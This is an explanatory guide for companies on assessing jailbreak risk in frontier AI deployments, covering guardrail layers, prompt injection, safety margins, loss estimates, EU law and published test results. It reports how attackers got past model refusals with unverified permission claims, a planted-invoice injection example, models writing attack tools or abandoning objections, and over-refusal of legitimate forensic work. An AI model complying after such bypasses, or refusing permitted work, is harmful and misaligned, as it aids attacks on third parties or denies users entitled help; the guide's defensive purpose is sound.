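# How companies should assess jailbreak risk before and after deploying a frontier AI model

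## What guardrails are and what it means to bypass them

A guardrail, which many sources call a "safeguard", is any measure meant to stop an AI model from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. Guardrails matter most on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Providers are the companies that develop these models and sell access to them. Deployers are organisations that use a model in their own work or products.

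A deployer gets the provider's guardrails along with the model, but can see little of how they work. Users can sometimes get past these guardrails with a jailbreak, or bypass, which is a way of prompting the model that evades them. The consequences can reach customers who had no part in the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government responded to one reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 with export controls, and Anthropic, the provider, suspended the model for everyone.

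### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a bank gives its programmers an assistant built on a frontier model, and one of them pastes in part of the payments code and asks whether it has security holes. This is routine work for the programmer, but a thief with the same code would start by asking the same question, so providers' guardrails cover this kind of request.

The bank's own software handles the request first. It attaches a system prompt, the bank's standing instructions on what the assistant is for, and it may run a filter that keeps data such as customers' account numbers from going out with the request. The bank can also add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes a simple kind, an ordinary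 language model with a short instruction to label a text harmful or not. Each check uses computing power and delays the answer, and a smaller checking model needs less computing power but may make more mistakes. The system prompt is only text that the model reads, so it works only as far as the provider has trained the model to rank such instructions above what the user types.

The provider's classifiers come next. SC Media reported at the launch of Fable 5 that its screening has two stages. The first checks the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, for signs of misuse. The second is a classifier. This order makes sense because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, checks on activations need little computing power and add almost no delay.

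A blocked request can still get an answer. When Fable 5's classifiers stopped a cybersecurity request, the user got a notice and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. As a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, according to Anthropic's system card, the report a provider publishes with a model to describe its tests and guardrails. If the bank chose Fable 5, it may be getting Opus 4.8's answers to cybersecurity questions.

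If a request passes the classifiers, the model itself may still decline. Providers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of good refusals, then rewarding the answers that human raters or another AI system prefer. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this method changes the model's surface behavior but leaves the underlying capability in place. Providers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, but much of that material makes a model useful to doctors and security staff, and a model can sometimes piece together the missing knowledge from what remains. More aggressive refusal training leads to over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests such as ordinary medical questions.

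As a last check before the programmer sees anything, a classifier can scan the answer as the model generates it and cut it off partway.

The remaining layer is monitoring after the fact. Some misuse shows only as a pattern across many requests, sessions and accounts, so a classifier that looks at one exchange and then discards it will miss it. For this reason, Anthropic began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days with Fable 5, as it explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. According to the post, deployers also have a reason to want this monitoring, because some of the misuse Anthropic has seen came from people using business customers' stolen credentials.

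Other providers use the same arrangement. OpenAI lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with "threat disruption" in its description of how it prepared the model GPT-6 Astra.

Control over these layers is lopsided when a deployer rents a model from its provider:

| Layer | Who sets it | What the deployer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and the deployer's own filters | Deployer | Write, test and change them at will |
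| Provider's input and output classifiers | Provider | Observe what they block; apply for vetted access with looser settings, where a programme exists |
| Refusal training | Provider | Choose a different model |
| Account monitoring | Provider | Under some arrangements, hold the data and review the flags |

Buying through a cloud company does not change this. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy page, which by November 2026 also listed the newer Fable 5.2, the same rules apply on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. Some customers can get an exemption from data retention, but the usage policy, real-time classifiers and Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply to all their traffic. Monitoring is the only provider-run layer over which customers have gained some control. Under a scheme Anthropic announced in September 2026, Anthropic runs the detection, but customers can store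 the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review what the automated systems flag. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

A company that downloads an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can run, gets the refusal training, because that is part of the model, but none of the layers that a provider operates around a hosted one. It has to supply its own classifiers and monitoring. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) expect systems with added guardrails to hold up better than bare models, so a published score for a bare model does not describe a deployment that has the other layers, or vice versa.

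### Jailbreak, prompt injection, error

News reports tend to use "jailbreak" for three events, which differ in who, if anyone, is attacking. The business examples here are hypothetical.

In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary. For example, a visitor to a travel company's website might manipulate the booking assistant into drafting a fraudulent letter that the model would refuse to write if asked directly.

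In a prompt injection, the user is a victim. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from Anthropic, defines prompt injections as "adversarial instructions hidden within content processed by AI models". For example, a fraudster plants text in a supplier invoice telling an AI assistant to change the bank details on file. An accounts clerk then asks the assistant to process a batch of invoices that includes this one. The clerk has done nothing wrong and may not notice the attack.

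An ordinary error involves no adversary. For example, an insurer's assistant might tell a policyholder that flood damage is covered when the policy excludes it. Guardrails against misuse would not catch this error, because the false answer is polite and appears harmless.

A company that confuses these events will choose the wrong remedy. Improving jailbreak resistance would not have helped the policyholder. Suspending the account makes sense for the travel site's visitor but would not help with the poisoned invoice, where the company should instead ask why the assistant could change bank details without a person's approval.

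Sometimes a person asks for something harmful in plain words and the model provides it. Maple and colleagues treat this as a baseline safety issue and reserve "jailbreak" for a prompt crafted to get around the safeguards. Anthropic likewise separates classifiers that fail to notice something from classifiers that someone has deliberately tricked. For a product open to the public, failing on a plain request may well be worse than a jailbreak, because it takes no skill and any customer could stumble on it.

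The other case is a user who gets the assistant to reveal its system prompt. In a July 2026 post about its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic treats this as entirely out of scope and does not intend to prevent it. A deployer that puts confidential pricing rules in its system prompt should therefore not count on the provider to keep them secret.

### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and the safety margin

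Real jailbreaks vary widely in what they get a model to do, and the differences are hard to understand without knowing what providers try to block.

Anthropic's July post sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders, and Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block all of them. High-risk dual use covers work that security professionals do every day but that looks just like an attack, such as breaking into a system to test it. Anthropic blocks that too. Low-risk dual use covers activity that favours defence. Anthropic expects many of these requests to pass but still blocks a large fraction of them. Benign work, such as debugging or applying patches, should go through.

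That last choice is the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks out of caution. Classifiers sometimes allow requests they should block. If the provider sets the blocking line exactly where harm begins, each of these mistakes lets something harmful through. If the provider moves the line back into harmless territory, most of them let through requests that would have done no damage.

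The bank programmer's question shows why requests can be hard to sort by risk. Finding a security hole counts as low-risk if other available tools could also find it, and high-risk if no other widely available model could. The programmer types the same words in both cases, and nobody knows beforehand which kind of hole the model will find.

The margin causes some honest users' requests to be blocked or downgraded. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, then spent the summer narrowing the model's guardrails. An August update, described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. With Fable 5.1 in September, users of Anthropic's programming tool could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity guardrails, partly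 because Anthropic now allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though still not to write code that exploits them. So the programmer's request, which might have gone to a weaker model in July, would probably go through in September even if the bank changed nothing. More caution does not always make a model equally less useful. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless ones.

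Jailbreaks vary in severity. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor when it gets a request past the classifier but only into the margin, or sometimes into ambiguous territory just beyond it. The classifier has failed, but the provider blocked that output only as a precaution. A narrow jailbreak that reaches harmful territory unblocks one specific behaviour. Anthropic rates most of these as low to moderate in severity, because an attacker usually needs to unblock more than one. Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are reusable techniques that work on most harmful requests in a whole domain.

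A headline saying that someone has "broken" a model's guardrails could describe any of these. Anthropic's view on 30 June 2026 was that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor and that nobody had found a universal one. The first claim calls for some caution, because Anthropic both sets the margin and grades the bypasses, and the wider it sets the margin, the more bypasses will count as minor. A deployer can avoid this problem by checking what the model produced and whether an older or freely available model would have produced it too.

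### Why no provider promises full robustness

Anthropic writes that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, and that it expects people to find many minor ones and some narrow harmful ones. OpenAI is less categorical in its account of Astra, but it reports that for GPT-5.6 it improved its defences against universal jailbreaks that its own automated red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it with permission) had found. After internal and external testing of Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", though the testing may have missed one.

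Bypasses are hard to rule out, partly because people can word a request in endlessly many ways and any test covers only a sample of them. Refusal training also leaves the capability inside the model, where a bypass can still draw it out.

A third obstacle would remain even if classifiers interpreted every message correctly. Anthropic points out that in cybersecurity, a legitimate request often differs from a criminal one only in who is asking and with whose permission. The text may not reveal either, so a hired tester and a criminal can send identical messages, and any rule based only on the message must allow both or refuse both. Providers can partly solve this by checking identities, which is why Anthropic runs access programmes with looser guardrails for vetted security and life-science organisations. For everyone else, blocking every harmful request would require blocking most cybersecurity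 requests, which would leave the model of little use to people who defend computer systems.

Every model's guardrails can be bypassed, so it is more useful to ask how much effort a bypass takes to find and use, how narrow it is, and how likely somebody is to notice it. Anthropic defends its classifiers in these terms. It says they make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce", that further layers of defence sit behind them, and that it aims to find the serious jailbreaks before criminals do. One technique might take a specialist weeks to develop, unlock a single behaviour and leave a trail that gets the account closed, while another is already online and works at the first try across a whole domain. The attack success rate alone, which is the share of attack attempts in a test that are judged to have succeeded, may not distinguish between them.

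These criteria fit a provider's concerns better than those of some deployers. Monitoring after the fact works well against an attacker who needs hundreds of requests, because the account can be closed partway through, but it can't recall an answer that has already been sent. If a company's main fear is a screenshot of its customer assistant producing something vile, a single answer does all the harm, and a narrow bypass is enough to get one. Such a company has to rely more on the layers that act before the user sees anything, and of these it controls only the system prompt and its own filters.

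## Deciding whether a deployment needs a guardrail assessment

Whether a deployment needs a guardrail test depends mostly on what could happen if someone bypassed the guardrails. Some deployments can go ahead without a test, while skipping it would be reckless for others, and a company can work out what a bypass could lead to before it does any testing.

### From a bypass to a loss

A jailbreak matters to a company only if someone with access to the model wants something its guardrails block, the model can supply it, and the resulting harm falls on the company or on people the company answers to.

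Reach is usually the easiest of these to establish. Employees use logged accounts and could lose their jobs for misusing the model, unlike visitors to a public website. However, anyone with an employee's password can also reach a staff-only deployment, and Anthropic has seen stolen business credentials in misuse cases.

An attacker's motive is easier to overlook. A person who wants help writing malware can subscribe to a coding tool or download a model without guardrails, so they have little reason to jailbreak a furniture shop's returns assistant. Doing so would give them almost no capability gain, meaning the ability to do things that other available tools don't already allow. But only the shop's assistant can provide an attacker with a discount on the shop's sofas, details of its customers, or a statement in its name. It may also provide free use of a model the shop pays for.

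A model's tools and permissions limit how much damage a jailbreak can cause. A model that only writes text can mislead or offend people, while one that can issue refunds can lose money directly. Some of the harm may fall on people who have no dealings with the company. The company's accounts won't show that harm, so assessors have to make a point of including it.

| Deployment | Who can reach it | What a bypass could get them | Who bears the harm | Assess the guardrails? |
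|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal writing assistant | Staff | Text they could get elsewhere | Hardly anyone | Usually not |
| Public customer chatbot | Anyone | Discounts, promises or offensive text in the company's name | The company and misled customers | Yes, against a short list of bad outcomes |
| Agent with access to company systems | Staff, and anyone whose text the agent reads | Payments, data, changes to systems | The company, its customers, sometimes outsiders | Yes, after cutting its permissions |
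| Self-hosted open-weight model | Depends on its use | Depends on its use | Depends on its use | Yes, if outsiders can reach it or it can act |

The writing assistant belongs in its row only as long as it just helps people write. If someone connects it to the shared drive, a bypass might expose salaries. Even then, a guardrail test is the wrong remedy, because the company can restrict the assistant to files its user is already allowed to open.

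A security team may need an assessment for the opposite reason, to check for over-refusal, where a model declines legitimate work. During a breach at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response, according to a newsletter from Cisco's threat-research group, Talos. A team that plans to rely on a model in an emergency should test for such refusals beforehand.

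Because of prompt injection, counting the people who have a login will understate who can reach an agent.

Hosting an open-weight model changes who maintains the guardrails more than it changes what an attacker could gain. Running an internal summarising tool on the company's own server doesn't change what the tool does, and nobody needs to steal access to a model they can download. But once the company makes such a model available to the public, it needs to check whether it has replaced the guardrails the provider would otherwise have supplied, and whether the replacements work.

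### What customers have done to company chatbots

The customers known to have manipulated company chatbots mostly wanted discounts or amusement. In February 2026 the owner of a British online shop asked Reddit for legal advice after a customer persuaded the shop's chatbot to offer a 25% discount, and then 80%. dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, reported that the goods were worth £8,000. The owner had installed the chatbot to answer questions overnight, and it had worked without trouble for more than six months before this customer spent an hour on it. It was not authorized to set prices, and it made up the discount code. The owner moved to cancel the order, and the customer threatened to sue.

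If £8,000 was the full price, honouring the discount would cost the shop about £6,400. The story comes entirely from the owner, though, and the outcome is not public.

Other cases did less damage. A Chevrolet dealer's bot agreed to sell a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1, though nobody appears to have bought one at that price. Marketers now study the episode in pieces such as Cut The SaaS's *Chatbot Case Study*. In January 2024, DPD's chatbot embarrassed the parcel company by insulting it, as Fortune (2024) recalled in an article about Nibble, a bot that haggles with shoppers. One user tried to make Nibble sell him a mattress for £500, and it refused. Others then tried their own tricks, and Nibble's co-founder said that none of them worked.

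Bargaining and plain error can cost a company as much as manipulation, and a jailbreak test would not have been much use in the two cases below. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* follows Robert Brown, a warranty company's customer, who turned down an offer that would have cost him $1,800 and asked for the maximum payout of $3,000 instead. The company's chat assistant agreed, and Brown wants the company to honour the agreement. In *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, Hughes (2026) reports that a car dealer revoked its chatbot's buy-back offer in June 2026 as too generous.

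The case that lawyers cite most also involved a chatbot error. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument, and Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about C$800 (University of Sydney, 2026).

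It is less clear whether a court would treat the British shop the same way. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article from a Syracuse University law journal, argues that a business should take responsibility for whatever its chatbot tells people. But Moffatt asked an honest question and relied on the answer, while the shop's customer worked for an hour to get a price that no shop would offer. A judge could reasonably hold that against the customer, but the shop would still have to pay a lawyer to defend the case.

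The known costs therefore range from nothing to several thousand pounds. Companies have good reason not to disclose expensive cases, so this range probably omits some of them.

### What attackers' own logs contain

In August 2026 Cisco Talos published an analysis of professional misuse, based on prompt logs that attackers had left on machines running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers were writing malware, running fraud and looking for security holes. Most of the time they simply claimed to have permission, and the model went along with it. Talos found no sophisticated trickery in the logs.

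When guardrails did activate, they often did so too late or were bypassed. One person with little grasp of programming was building a tool to knock websites offline, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs for that purpose. The model objected repeatedly, but only after it had written the basic tool. In a bulk-email project, the model objected that the recipients had never signed up, but dropped the objection after the operator made a single unverified claim about where the addresses came from. After a refusal, another attacker switched to an uncensored model and went on to copy a database of more than 1,300 users.

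Some refusals held. Models asked several would-be bug hunters for written proof of authorisation, and one refused to run an exploit against a live website. In other conversations, the operator who got that refusal secured compliance with a short claim to own the site. Compliance did not guarantee a successful attack. A password attack that the model built for the same operator tried around 1.9 million candidates without a successful login.

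Talos's analysis describes cases but doesn't count attackers or refused requests, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from it. The sample consists of people careless enough to leave their logs exposed. It also overrepresents guardrail failures, because anyone whom the guardrails discouraged early would have left little evidence. Still, Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that the attackers mostly used closed models, which suggests that in many of these cases the provider's safeguards were in place and failed to stop the attackers.

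The attackers used coding tools directly, and their victims were mostly third parties, such as website owners and app users. A company that offers a general coding agent to outsiders should therefore give such criminals substantial weight in its risk estimate, but a company that runs a customer chatbot should not, because they have better tools available than a chatbot.

The logs also help companies decide what to test. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* recommends first testing whether an attacker can succeed by simply claiming to have permission, and only then testing more exotic attacks. It also recommends checking permission in a system that the conversation cannot reach. Convective builds guardrails for clients, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice follows from the evidence. An agent that changes an account because a user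 claims to own it has the weakness that Talos describes, whatever the model's benchmark scores.

### Putting numbers on it

A rough estimate of the yearly loss from bypasses needs four figures:

expected loss = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that a success causes harm × loss when it does

Suppose visitors to a retailer's public chatbot make 2,000 attempts a year to get it to misbehave, and 5% succeed (all figures here are invented). Most of those 100 successes produce harmless output, such as poems, that nobody else sees. If 2% of the successes cause harm, at £3,000 each, the expected loss is £6,000 a year. A £15,000 assessment would not pay for itself in that year even if it led to a perfect fix.

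Now suppose that the bot can create discount codes and the checkout accepts them. Far more of the successful jailbreaks would cost money, say 30%, and the expected loss would rise to £90,000. Guardrails that halved the success rate would save £45,000. Making the checkout ignore any code that the bot creates would bring the loss back to £6,000, saving £84,000, and might take a programmer an afternoon.

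An agent that pays suppliers has fewer attackers, but a successful attack can lose the company more money. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent faces 40 attempts a year, of which 10% succeed. A quarter of the successes lead to a wrong payment, and the average loss is £200,000. The company can then expect one wrong payment a year, for an expected annual loss of £200,000. If an employee must approve each payment and catches 90% of the wrong ones, the expected loss falls to £20,000 a year, plus the cost of the employee's time.

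The chance of success is usually the hardest of the four figures to know, and it is the only one that a jailbreak test measures directly. The company can often determine the others from its own records and system design. It should also expect the figures to change together, because attempts and successes will both jump once a trick that works on its chatbot spreads on social media.

Expected cost can also understate the danger of a rare but very large loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £50 million has an expected cost of £50,000, but a company that could not survive the loss should not treat it like a £50,000 bill. And if the figure for loss includes only what the company itself would pay, it leaves out the harm a bypass does to other people, however severe.

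### When a test is worth paying for

An evaluation is worth paying for only if some possible result would change a decision. If the company would launch the product in the same form whatever the test found, even a well-run test has no value for that decision, or what decision theorists call no "value of information".

For the payments agent, suppose that having an employee approve every payment costs £60,000 a year. With the figures above, each percentage point of attack success costs £20,000 a year without approval and £2,000 with it. The company should therefore let the agent pay by itself unless more than about 3.3% of attempts succeed, the rate at which the two options cost the same.

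Suppose the company thinks that the true rate is either 1% or 10%, and considers both equally likely. The yearly costs, including the approver's time, are then:

| True success rate | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £20,000 | £62,000 |
| 10% | £200,000 | £80,000 |
| Average | £110,000 | £71,000 |

Without a test, the company should choose approval, at an average cost of £71,000. With a perfect test, it could skip approval if the rate is 1% and require approval if the rate is 10%, which would lower the average cost to £50,000. A perfect test is therefore worth £21,000 in the first year, and a real test is worth less because its result can be wrong.

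If the company instead believed that the rate was between 5% and 20%, every possible result would favour requiring approval, so it should require approval without paying for the test. Most tests of an internal writing assistant are unnecessary for the same reason, because no plausible success rate would lead anyone to withdraw it.

An assessment might lead the company to pick a different model, add a filter, remove a tool, or restrict the product to logged-in customers, rather than simply launch or cancel it. It helps to write down beforehand which results would trigger which changes. If nobody can do that, the assessment probably won't affect the deployment.

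### Three views of whose job it is

People who accept all of this arithmetic can still disagree about which of the four figures a deployer should try to change.

One view is that deployers should leave model-level testing to providers and to government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Providers see attacks across all their customers and can act on them. Anthropic, for example, has updated the classifiers built into Claude after analysing how attackers misused it. A deployer that finds a universal jailbreak can do little except report it, and thousands of customers would waste money by paying for the same tests of the same model.

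This argument is persuasive for the gravest misuse, such as help with biological weapons, which most companies couldn't test for competently and shouldn't try to. But a provider has no reason to check whether a particular furniture shop's bot will give away sofas. The Talos logs also give some reason to doubt that a provider's testing is enough even for cybercrime, which providers do work to prevent.

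The opposite view is that every deployer must test, because its system prompt, documents, connected tools and added filters all affect how the model behaves and what users can get out of it. A provider cannot test a combination it has never seen. On this view, the British shop's six quiet months were not evidence of safety, because nobody had yet tried hard to get a discount.

The British shop needed a guardrail assessment, but not every deployment does. A company whose staff use a model to shorten memos would learn nothing it could act on. A bad test can also do harm if a few dozen failed jailbreak attempts persuade a manager that an agent can safely handle payments unsupervised. For a small public chatbot, two employees could spend an afternoon trying to get it to offer a discount, make a false promise and say something offensive. The shop owner would probably have been glad of the results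 of such a test.

A third approach is to assume that somebody will turn the model against the company, and to secure everything around it. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay posted on X in October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should treat frontier models, closed or open-weight, as they treat powerful employees. Like anyone with access to important systems, he says, a model can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control even if it isn't malicious. Companies already manage this risk with employees by establishing identity, limiting privileges, logging activity and setting boundaries.

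Nadella argues that these controls must sit outside the model. He traces this to a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to tamper with the mechanism that enforces its permissions. Using a second model to watch the first does not satisfy this principle, because the company then has one system it cannot inspect guarding another. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, compares the model to a brilliant analyst, who does not get signing rights over the treasury account.

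Nadella's approach is to set the chance of success in the formula to 100% and reduce the other figures. The hypothetical payments agent would then have an expected loss of £2 million a year without approvals and £200,000 with them. If the payment system also refused any payment above £5,000, the expected loss would drop to £5,000, plus the approver's time. The big advantage of this approach is that the company could reach that figure without knowing how easily anyone can jailbreak the model.

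Nadella's argument has limits. An agent needs some permissions to be useful, and an attacker can misuse those permissions. Restricting the chatbot's access to other systems would not have prevented the DPD embarrassment, because the problem was what the chatbot said. Controls outside the model can also fail, so they need testing too. Nadella's principles include continuously testing the whole system, including with attacks, so his essay is not a reason to skip testing. Microsoft sells the kind of identity and monitoring software that Nadella recommends, which gives the company a commercial interest in the argument but does not make it wrong.

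A company should contain an agent that has access to its systems before testing it. Containment reduces the loss from jailbreaks however often they succeed, and an earlier test would measure a system that the company is about to change. With a public chatbot there is less to contain, so the company has to rely more on testing what the bot will say.

### What the law asks of deployers

A test that would change no business decision can still be worth doing if the law requires it. The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers directly. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and postponed many of its obligations, so older compliance guides have the wrong dates for them.

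| Duty on deployers | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy | Already applies |
| Do not use AI to make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Oversee, monitor and log stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The literacy duty covers staff and others who operate AI on the company's behalf. The amended text requires the company to take measures to support their understanding, but states that it need not guarantee any particular level. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that in practice enforcement can start only in countries that have set up their authority.

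The ban on sexual images applies to a deployer only if it uses a system to generate them. It does not cover accidental generation or lawful use of a system with inadequate safeguards. Companies that offer an image generator to the public under their own name should be more careful, because the Act may treat them as the system's provider. Providers need reasonable safeguards that account for foreseeable circumvention.

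High-risk uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, will require deployers of these systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. It must report serious incidents immediately. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their existing governance rules.

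Article 26 does not require jailbreak testing. But a company that cannot detect a bypass will struggle to monitor or report it, and suspending the system will be disruptive if the company has no fallback.

Article 15 of the Act sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, which the system's provider must meet. The Act uses "provider" more broadly than the AI industry does. The definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page includes an organisation that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a credit-assessment tool on a rented model could therefore be the tool's provider. If so, it would have to show that the tool itself is robust. The bank should settle this with a lawyer before it decides how much testing to do, because some of that testing could be legally required.

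In the United States, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations map how and where they will use a system before they measure its risks, then evaluate and document its security and resilience. A 2024 companion document on generative AI suggests red-teaming against attacks such as prompt injection. Under the framework, each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, so a deployer still has to make the estimates itself.

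## Published evidence on how well models resist jailbreaks

A company can start estimating the chance that a jailbreak attempt succeeds with the measurements that providers, government institutes and independent testers publish for free. Most of these organizations test whether a model will help with weapons or cyberattacks, and each sets its own rules for what counts as a success, so few of their figures are suitable for a retailer's loss estimate. The figures are more useful for comparing models and for deciding what a company still has to test itself.

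### What providers report about their own models

The first thing to check in a system card is how much of the system the provider tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) measures the jailbreak resistance of the model alone, without OpenAI's production classifiers. The attacks come from OpenAI's own red-teaming and adapt over several turns of conversation. OpenAI says the classifiers make jailbreaking much harder, so the score probably understates how well customers are protected.

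OpenAI tested its real-time monitoring system separately, on conversations it chose for their difficulty. The system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The model itself may still refuse some of the requests that the monitor misses.

OpenAI also tested all the layers together. It used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. With the guardrails on, the attacker's success rate fell to 10.0%, and after further fixes it fell to 0%. The drop to 10.0% is good evidence that the outer layers matter. The 0% is weaker evidence because it applies to one attack that OpenAI had already studied, and a new attack may do better.

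Failure rates also depend on who is asking. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, gave an unsafe answer 1.8% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult prompts about hate and harassment. OpenAI also replayed ordinary ChatGPT conversations using the new model and estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. The categories don't match exactly, but the first rate is about 200 times the second. A shop whose customers mostly ask its chatbot about deliveries should expect a rate closer to the second until someone starts attacking the chatbot.

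A new version can do worse than its predecessor on some tests. GPT-5.6 Sol handled 94.3% of the most serious biology prompts safely, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5, but it was much less likely to refuse harmless biology requests. Its score on gory content fell from 80.0% to 70.8%, which might matter to a children's service but not to a law firm. The main change in the next generation was a large improvement in cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra has since replaced GPT-6 Astra, and a buyer should look for the newer model's figure before assuming that the improvement carried over.

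Companies reading Anthropic's cards also need to check which product was tested, because Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology guardrails and is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations for the previous version on Mythos 5.1. Those results describe the model that both products share, but Fable customers also get stricter classifiers.

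Even after Anthropic narrowed those classifiers for Fable 5.1, they were still more likely to trigger than the ones on Anthropic's Opus 5, which may matter more to a software company than any jailbreak result. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the Fable 5.2 system card chapter by chapter. Buyers who read only the launch post will miss the card's coverage of safeguards and harmlessness in its fourth chapter and of prompt injection in its fifth, which is about agents.

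Google DeepMind puts full evaluation results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the cards can change after publication, so a company should keep a dated copy of any card it relies on. For Gemini 4, a buyer can compare Google's reported results with Gray Swan's outside test scores, discussed below.

Providers pay for this testing, choose what to test and decide what to publish. In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has outside experts grade AI companies, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, a D-. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a C+ means "uneven validity or elicitation" and "little external input".

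The cards also focus on catastrophes. OpenAI says it worries much less about jailbreaks that work for a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and finding a new jailbreak for each one would be too burdensome for the attacker. That reasoning is sensible for protecting a power grid, but it means the cards are of little use to a company whose main fear is a single offensive answer.

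### What government testers find with inside access

Before GPT-5.6 came out, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its guardrails over several rounds, and OpenAI made changes after each. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them, with no apparent loss of capability. OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and worked to block them before launch. AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

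The testers had help that no criminal would get. They could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, knew the exact wording of its policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In earlier work on biology safeguards, according to OpenAI, the institute could also use versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI switched off individual defences so that the testers could probe the others one at a time. Testing with this much access is a good way to find weaknesses before launch, but it is a poor guide to how long an outsider would need, so companies should not use "within hours" in their loss estimates.

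OpenAI also works with the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers fund both bodies, which makes them more independent than a provider's own red team. But when their findings appear in a system card, the provider has written the description. Buyers should also check what the government testers were looking for. The Fable 5.2 card's section on testing by the UK institute is in the chapter on alignment, which concerns the model's own conduct, so a good result there would not be evidence of jailbreak resistance.

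The institute's most useful finding for most businesses comes from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about models released in 2025. His team at the institute needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for the biological misuse that its provider had worked hardest to prevent, but only about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful categories. Davies says this is how a model can look robust in its system card even though people are posting its toxic output online soon after release.

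Both times are probably out of date, because the team eventually jailbroke every frontier model it attacked then, and providers have since added more layers of defense. The times differed because providers invest most in preventing the worst harms, and they still do. A company can therefore infer very little from a strong result on bioweapons about whether users can get its chatbot to write something racist.

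### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. It ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

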